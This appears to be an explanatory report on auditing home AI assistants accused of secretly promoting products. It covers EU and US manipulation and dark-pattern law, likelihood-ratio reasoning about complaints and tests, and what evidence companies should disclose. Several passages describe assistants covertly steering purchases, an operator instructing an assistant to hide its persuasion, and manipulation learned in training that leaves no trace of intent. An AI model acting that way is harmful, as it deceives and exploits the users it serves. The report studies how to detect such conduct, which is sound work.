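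Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that an earlier draft of the article missed important cases because it referred to behaviour but not preferences. The final version doesn't refer to preferences either. They pointed out that a system could change what people like now and affect what they do much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. For example, a speaker could spend a year getting a family used to expensive capsules. They also wanted regulators to judge manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness, the criteria of Carroll and colleagues. This would make the law more precise, but it would also require evidence about intent that outsiders can rarely get.

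The AI Act covers harm that accumulates, but in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the law will prevent the harm from months of seemingly insignificant exchanges with a chatbot, because no single reply has to look manipulative. He also argues that telling people they are talking to an AI is weak protection, because some evidence suggests that such labels make people trust the system more. His main examples are therapy chatbots. A kitchen speaker that mostly reports the weather is less worrying, though it stays in the home for years.

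### Platforms and unfair commercial practices in Europe

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach requires neither intent nor proof of harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of them under this article. X had sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking who was buying them. The evidence was the difference between what the tick implied and what X did, much as in the Vizio case.

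The article is of limited use for home AI devices because it applies only to platforms that spread their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It doesn't cover a thermostat and may not cover a voice assistant. It also excludes anything already covered by the EU's laws on data protection and unfair commercial practices.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the law most likely to apply to a speaker that sells things. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that cause, or are likely to cause, the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. A practice can be aggressive without any false statement if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a person's freedom of choice. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic €1.1 million under these rules for pressing children to buy with phrases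 such as "Get it now" and misleading countdown timers. Epic disputed the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that a practice can be misleading even if it affected only one person and the company made an honest mistake. In that case, decided in 2015, the Hungarian cable company UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, so he cancelled too late and had to pay about €18 for service he didn't want. In 2024 the court added that the "average consumer" can be subject to cognitive biases, but that somebody has to show that a practice was likely to exploit those biases in the particular case.

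The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and subscription traps more specifically than existing rules do. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before the Act can bind any company, so for now a complaint in Europe has to rely on the existing rules.

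### Whether feeling manipulated has ever counted

A person's feeling of being manipulated did not prove a violation in any of these cases. Customers' reports were stronger evidence when they described something specific, such as a charge they had not approved, and when there were many of them. The million complaints to Epic helped show that the buttons caused unwanted purchases and that the company knew. The Hungarian customer succeeded alone because he had the wrong date in writing.

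The Prime settlement comes closest to accepting people's own word. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months were due an automatic refund of up to $51. Those who used up to ten could claim the same amount by confirming on a form that they had enrolled unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel. The order did not allow Amazon to apply any other criteria. Customers who used more than ten benefits could not get a refund by making such a statement.

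These rules combine a statement with a record of use that makes it believable, since people who joined Prime on purpose would normally use it. The court in the Cyberspace.com case drew the same inference from unused internet accounts. But the Prime rules only divide up money Amazon had already agreed to pay. They allow some mistaken claims to avoid millions of individual disputes. A court deciding whether Amazon had broken the law would have wanted more evidence.

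The inference also works poorly for products people keep using. The family that bought the coffee machine uses it every morning, and would do so whether or not the speaker had steered the purchase.

### Interfaces with no screen

The clearest ruling against Amazon relied on pictures of web pages. If a smart speaker had offered the same trial aloud, the family would have had only its memory of the offer as evidence. The Prime order requires Amazon to keep a copy of each "page or screen" in the enrolment and cancellation processes on all devices, but it doesn't mention spoken offers, so it doesn't fully solve this problem.

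Its rule on cancellation is more helpful. Amazon must let people cancel through the same medium they used to sign up, so anyone who joined by speaking to Alexa should be able to cancel the same way. An auditor can test this in a minute and record the attempt on a phone.

It is harder to judge whether a spoken disclosure was clear, because there is no small print to look for, but a device can still say the price too fast or bury it in a long sentence. Many FTC orders require audible disclosures to be delivered at a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary people can easily follow. The Prime order has a shorter definition, which requires a disclosure to be easily noticeable and easily understandable. Either standard could apply to a smart speaker, but checking compliance would require the audio, since a transcript doesn't preserve speed.

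American telemarketing rules offer a precedent. A telephone seller who already has a customer's account details and offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription must record the whole call. A smart speaker with a payment card on file is in a similar position, but the rule was written for telephone calls and probably doesn't cover it. Extending the rule to smart speakers would give regulators a record of the sale comparable to Amazon's checkout pages. It would also mean keeping more recordings from people's homes, which the government objected to when the recordings were of children.

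A conversational assistant can word an offer differently for each customer, so a single recording may not be representative. The FTC would need the company's logs or a large number of test conversations. The Prime order lets FTC staff pose as customers, which is a small-scale version of testing with controlled accounts.

### Should the law depend on effects?

One argument for rules based on effect is that proof of intent is usually inside the company, which can avoid creating it. According to the FTC, when an Amazon manager raised a concern about Prime in a widely circulated email chain, a vice president replied that "it's not appropriate to have this conversation over email". If liability depended on intent, firms would have good reason to put less in writing and to stop surveying customers who might complain. A system that learned in training to manipulate people might leave no evidence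 of intent.

The usual reply is that every successful advertisement changes some people's decisions, so a law that prohibited changing decisions would prohibit selling. An honest demonstration of a coffee machine leads some people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and so does a smart speaker's truthful warning that the old machine is beyond repair.

Under these laws, a changed decision is not enough to prove manipulation. Each law also requires something else, such as a misleading statement, an injury people could not avoid or an impaired ability to choose. The AI Act's recitals state that common and lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself, and the Commission's guidelines exclude persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The disagreement is about how clear these conditions are. It is easy to check whether something happened "before obtaining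 billing information", but two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a cheerful voice impairs autonomy.

Goodwin notes that Judge Chun rejected Amazon's argument that even ROSCA was too vague to enforce. The ruling does little to protect the broader definitions from the same objection, because ROSCA's duties are far more specific than a ban on impairing choice. Companies could fairly ask regulators for examples of what is allowed.

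Comparing two designs can give more objective evidence of the effect. Suppose 12% of shoppers join a subscription through the existing page and 7% join when the page states the price and renewal terms beside the button. If shoppers were assigned to the pages at random, the clearer page reduced sign-ups by five per hundred shoppers. A clumsier layout may explain some of that drop, but the rest comes from shoppers who would have joined only because they did not understand the terms, and the company cannot defend those sign-ups as ordinary persuasion. Companies routinely run such tests, so a regulator can often ask for existing results.

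The table gives the answers for each law. "Judgment" includes rulings that a court made before trial.

| Law | Intent | Effect on decisions | Deception | Harm | Evidence in a leading case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Not required | Likely effect is enough | Required | Not required | Small print, and under 1% of buyers using the service (Cyberspace.com, judgment) |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Not required | Not required | Not required | Substantial and not reasonably avoidable | Charges without consent, complaints and internal messages (Amazon apps, judgment) |
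| ROSCA | Not required, but penalties depend on knowledge | Not required | Not required | Not required | Images showing the order of the checkout pages (Amazon Prime, judgment) |
| State dark-pattern definitions | A factor in California | Substantially impaired choice | Not required | Not required | Two steps to refuse, one to accept (Honda, settlement) |
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Required for some claims | Required for some claims | Required for the claims about televisions | Not required in suits by the state | Untested in the cases that Samsung and LG settled |
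| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Objective or effect | Required | One of three prohibited techniques | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Described only in the Commission's guidelines |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not required | Impaired choice is one route | Another route | Not required | "Verified" ticks sold without meaningful checks (X, Commission decision) |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not required | Likely effect is enough | One route; aggressive pressure is another | Not required | A wrong date given to one customer (UPC, judgment) |

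## Weighing the evidence and reporting a verdict

By the end of an audit, the complaint, the logs and the tests may support different conclusions. The coffee family may be sure that their speaker's assistant secretly promotes products, while the device's history is ambiguous and a test on new accounts finds no sign of promotion. The auditor has to work out how much each piece of evidence should change the probability that the family is right.

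### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two rival explanations. If *H* is the claim that the assistant is secretly promoting products and *E* is a piece of evidence, the ratio is

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. The odds of a claim are the probability that it's true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. The auditor multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio to get the odds after it.

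*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends that in court the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury apply it to their own prior odds. An auditor who publishes the ratio lets a regulator and a manufacturer do the same, even if they start from very different opinions. However, Gruber (2025), in *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, notes that digital forensic scientists rarely give structured estimates of uncertainty.

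### A worked case

The calculation for the coffee family needs five numbers, and only one of them comes from an experiment.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of secret promotion before any evidence | 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that a user reports bias if the assistant is promoting products | 22.3% | Measured in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues |
| Chance that a user reports bias if it isn't | 10% | Assumed |
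| Chance that a controlled test detects real promotion (its power) | 80% | Assumed |
| Chance that the test finds promotion where there is none | 5% | Assumed |

The likelihood ratio of a complaint is 0.223 / 0.10 = 2.23. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 2.23 gives odds of 0.248, or a probability of 0.248 / 1.248. The complaint therefore doubles the probability of secret promotion from 10% to about 20%, but innocence is still four times as likely.

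If the family had noticed nothing, the ratio would have been 0.777 / 0.90 = 0.86, and the probability would have fallen only from 10% to about 9%. Most users miss real promotion, so their failure to notice any is very weak evidence that there is none.

The auditor then runs a test with controlled accounts. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which raises the odds from 0.248 to 3.96 and the probability to about 80%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 and lowers the probability to about 5%.

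Without the complaint, the same positive test would have raised the probability that the claim is true from 10% to only 64%. Treating the claim as 95% certain because the test has a 5% error rate is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence.

### How much the assumptions matter

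The table shows how the result changes with the prior and the false-alarm rate. The first number in each cell is the probability after a complaint, and the second is the probability after a complaint and a positive test.

| Prior | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4%, then 42% | 2%, then 26% | 1%, then 15% |
| 10% | 33%, then 89% | 20%, then 80% | 11%, then 66% |
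| 30% | 66%, then 97% | 49%, then 94% | 32%, then 88% |

If the prior probability of steering is 1%, the assistant is probably not steering people even after a complaint and a positive test. The prior therefore needs to be based on facts, such as whether the operator sells placements in the assistant's answers.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 10% is close to the results of the book experiment, where 10.7% and 11.7% of users reported bias in the two systems that did no more than list promoted books first. Using those rates instead would put the probability of steering after a complaint at 19% and 17%, but they aren't true false-alarm rates because both systems favoured some books. If the operator has also told the assistant to hide its persuasion, only 14.6% of users notice, and a complaint raises the probability of steering to 14%.

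Silence is even weaker evidence in a real home, where nobody asks people whether they noticed bias. Suppose 2% of households complain when their assistant is promoting products, and 0.9% complain when it isn't. A complaint is then about as informative as before, but silence lowers the probability that the assistant is promoting products from 10% to only 9.9%.

The test's 80% power is also optimistic, because it assumes that the auditor tests the right product. People who noticed persuasion in the book experiment were right about roughly 80% of the books they named, so an auditor who tests only the brand in the complaint will sometimes test the wrong one. This reduces the power to about 65%, and the probability of steering after a negative result is then 8% instead of 5%.

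The 5% error rate accounts only for chance, but a real difference can also have an innocent cause. An assistant may favour a brand because its training text mentions that brand often, and a statistical test at the 5% threshold would correctly detect the difference. If such causes raise the false positive rate to 15%, the probability that the device is steering, given the complaint and a positive test, is 57% instead of 80%.

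An honest report would therefore give a range. The University of Dundee's *2.6 Communicating uncertainty* says that the British forensic regulator and the European network of forensic institutes accept a single ratio, a range of ratios or an equivalent verbal statement. For the family's complaint, the ratio ranges from about 1.1 if the false-alarm rate is 20% to about 4.5 if it is 5%. A verbal statement is easier to read than a ratio but easier to misunderstand, a problem that *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) addresses. A household told that the evidence gives "moderate support" to its complaint could conclude that the complaint is probably true, when the probability may still be 20%.

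### Counting the same evidence twice

Auditors can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the claim is true. Suppose the father complains, and then the mother does too. Multiplying by 2.23 twice raises the probability to 36%. But if she is repeating what he told her at breakfast, she would have complained whether or not the assistant was promoting anything, and the probability should stay at 20%. The correct ratio for her complaint is

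P(second complaint | first complaint, *H*) / P(second complaint | first complaint, not *H*).

Repeated tests can have the same problem. Two positive tests raise the probability to 98% only if their errors are independent. If both used a control speaker with outdated software, the second may only have repeated the first one's mistake. A speaker's activity history and the company's reply to a data request may also come from the same database, in which case their agreement does little to confirm either. Choosing a high prior because the family complained, and then multiplying by the ratio for the complaint, counts the complaint twice.

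### A scale of verdicts

To reach a verdict on the family's complaint, the auditor needs more than the probability of secret promotion and should answer separately whether the device acted, whether behaviour changed and whether anyone intended it. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) uses a "Certainty Scale" to make examiners' opinions on digital evidence more consistent. For a home device, four verdicts are enough. The table gives the minimum evidence for three of them, and the fourth, "not established", applies when the evidence meets none of these standards.

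| Question | Established | Probable | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the device act as described? | A record of the event and an independent source that confirms it, or a positive controlled test repeated on new accounts | One reliable record or one positive test | Working equipment that would have recorded the event shows no trace of it |
| Did behaviour change? | A randomised comparison whose margin of error excludes zero | A randomised comparison of a similar feature among similar people | A randomised comparison precise enough to exclude any effect that matters |
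| Did anyone intend it? | Instructions, contracts or launch criteria that name the effect as a goal; for an aim learned in training, copies that behave differently when the reward changes | A device that keeps adapting to produce the effect, or a company that knew of the effect and kept the feature | Complete instructions, contracts and training records that point to another cause |

"Not established" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether something happened, so it is a weaker verdict than "did not happen". Suppose there is a 10% chance that the speaker recorded the dinner, and that its voice history would show nine out of ten such recordings. Finding no entry lowers the probability to about 1%, which is close to "did not happen". But if someone had set the history to delete itself, so that only one recording in ten would still be there, finding no entry would lower the probability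 only to about 9%, and the verdict should be "not established".

Courts face the same difficulty. *Digital evidence, 'absence' of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning* (Biedermann and Vuille, 2016) examines a Swiss trial for attempted homicide and the drawbacks for the defence when experts present only part of the digital evidence. An auditor can avoid some of these problems by stating how likely the record would be to be missing under each explanation.

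A verdict about behaviour must also specify whose behaviour it covers. A trial establishes only an average effect, but its results can sometimes show that an effect on an individual is probable. In the book experiment, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a promoted book from 26.8% to 61.2%. Out of every 61 people who chose one after persuasion, at most 27 would have done so anyway, so persuasion changed the choices of at least 34, or 56%. If we know only that a person was in this group and chose a promoted book, it is more likely than not that the assistant changed their choice. With concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives a minimum of 34%, which is too low to support that conclusion.

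In the coffee family's case, their account and the speaker's history show that the speaker named the brand. The evidence doesn't show whether the speaker used their dinner conversation, because the only recorded fragment doesn't contain the brand and may be incomplete. It also doesn't show that the answer changed what they bought or that anyone intended it to.

### The cost of each error

How much evidence is enough depends on what the auditor intends to do with it. Let *A* be the cost of acting on a false complaint and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice on average when the probability that the complaint is true exceeds

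*A* / (*A* + *M*).

Switching off product suggestions is only a small inconvenience for a household. If doing so needlessly is a ninth as bad as leaving real promotion running, the threshold is 10%, and the family should switch them off after the complaint alone. The threshold for publicly accusing a company is 90% if a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing real promotion, and even the positive test isn't enough to reach it.

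A false accusation of steering harms the company and its staff, and may lead a blind customer to give up a speaker they rely on. Wrongly dismissing a complaint harms the household and everyone else who uses the same assistant, while the company keeps the revenue. An auditor paid by the company may therefore require too much evidence, and one working for a campaign group may require too little. Before seeing the results, both should state how much evidence they will require.

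The larger problem is secret promotion in households that never complain. Suppose the numbers from the worked case held across 1,000 households, each with a different assistant. Of the 100 households with secret promotion, 22 would complain, as would 90 of the other 900. Testing every assistant that drew a complaint would find 18 of the 100 that promote and wrongly flag four or five that don't. Another 78 promoting assistants would go untested because nobody complained. Testing 100 randomly chosen households that didn't complain would find about seven more, along with four or five false positives. These random tests are a good use of an auditor's time, and they help people who didn't know they needed help.

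### Explaining the findings

A correct verdict may not change what the household believes. In *More Than Just Data*, a 2025 survey of 35 people by Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues, 63% (22 people) thought companies use audio to target advertisements. The researchers offered other explanations, but technical and legal clarifications had limited impact. People who distrusted voice assistants were especially likely to keep their belief. The sample was small, and a correlation can't show whether distrust sustains the belief or the belief causes distrust.

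People who reject such explanations aren't necessarily unreasonable. A company would deny listening whether or not it listened, so its denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A general account of how advertising works doesn't show what happened in a particular kitchen either.

A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, reported by PsyPost, found that corrections of conspiracy beliefs tended to work better when they addressed the particular belief and gave an alternative explanation. For the coffee family, an auditor could show them their daughter's 21:15 question about coffee machines instead of lecturing them on encryption. The finding may not fully apply here, because people can suspect a speaker of listening without believing in a conspiracy. They may also accept the new explanation without giving up the old one, as the survey by Segijn and colleagues suggested.

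Auditors probably do well to begin with what the family got right. The speaker did name the brand, and it did record a few seconds of dinner. The auditor can then explain what remains unknown and what evidence would settle it. The aim is for the family's confidence to match the evidence, and they may still suspect the speaker afterward.

### Training people to recognise persuasion

Teaching people about persuasion before anything goes wrong might produce better complaints. *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions* (Markus, Baumann and Pfister, 2025) tested two online modules on voice assistants in April 2024, each about 25 minutes long. Thirty-six students took the first, which explained why people treat machines as human, beginning with Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes. Thirty-four took the second, which used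 case studies to give them practice in spotting tactics, such as an assistant's use of praise and questions to keep a conversation going, and taught ways to resist them.

The students answered the same questions on a scale from 1 to 5 before and after the training. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Average answer | First module, before → after | Second module, before → after |
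|---|---|---|
| Awareness that assistants try to persuade and sell | 2.75 → 3.21* | 2.98 → 3.73* |
| Belief that one can recognise persuasion | 3.31 → 3.08 | 3.00 → 3.44* |
| Belief that one can resist it | 3.31 → 3.19 | 3.29 → 3.29 |
| Belief that one can avoid it | 3.42 → 3.00* | 3.62 → 3.35 |
| Trust in assistants with personal data | 2.29 → 1.96* | 2.35 → 1.92* |

Only the second module made students more confident that they could recognise persuasion. Neither made them feel better able to resist it, and the first left them less confident that they could avoid it. Markus and colleagues suggest that this drop in confidence may be an "aha" moment rather than a failure. Lower confidence may well be more accurate, given how often people miss real steering.

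The study had no untrained control group. The students answered the second set of questions immediately after the lesson, so they may have repeated what they had just read, that assistants persuade people. Most were women of about 20, and nearly half used voice assistants less than once a month or never. Nobody tested whether the students could spot a real attempt at persuasion, or followed up with them later.

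An auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, which is missing. If training raised correct reports from 22.3% to 40% but also raised false alarms from 10% to 18%, a complaint would still have a likelihood ratio of 2.2, so there would be more complaints but each would be as weak as evidence as before. A better trial would randomly assign people to training or no training, then give half of each group an assistant that promotes products and the other half a neutral one.

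### What a company should disclose

Outsiders can't verify a company's denial from a certificate alone. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, and questions whether compliance with the relevant American standard provides adequate assurance. It draws on an earlier warning that courts may mistake conformity with an empty standard for scientific validity. A smart speaker could similarly meet a privacy standard that doesn't cover whether anyone paid for its recommendations.

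Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing conversational assistants is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A company that denies secret promotion should therefore give an independent auditor:

- the assistant's instructions for the period in question, with every change and its date;
- a list of paid placements and the rules for ranking products;
- the rewards used in training and the measure that decided whether to launch the feature;
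- the household's records, with the account holder's permission, including unprompted suggestions and how long the company keeps each kind of record;
- the results of its holdouts, including outcomes that showed no effect;
- test accounts, some of them with all commercial promotion switched off.

With the last item, outsiders could ask people who had used the version without promotion whether they noticed any promotion. The share who said yes would be the false-alarm rate, for which the worked case had only an assumed value.

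Companies can reasonably object that publishing all this would reveal trade secrets and help sellers manipulate the rankings. They could instead show it to a reviewer who must keep it confidential but is free to publish the verdict. Suppose the reviewer would clear nine in ten assistants that don't secretly promote anything, and mistakenly clear one in ten that do. If the complaint and the positive test had put the probability of secret promotion at 80%, clearance would lower it to about 31%, whereas a bare denial from the company would leave it unchanged.
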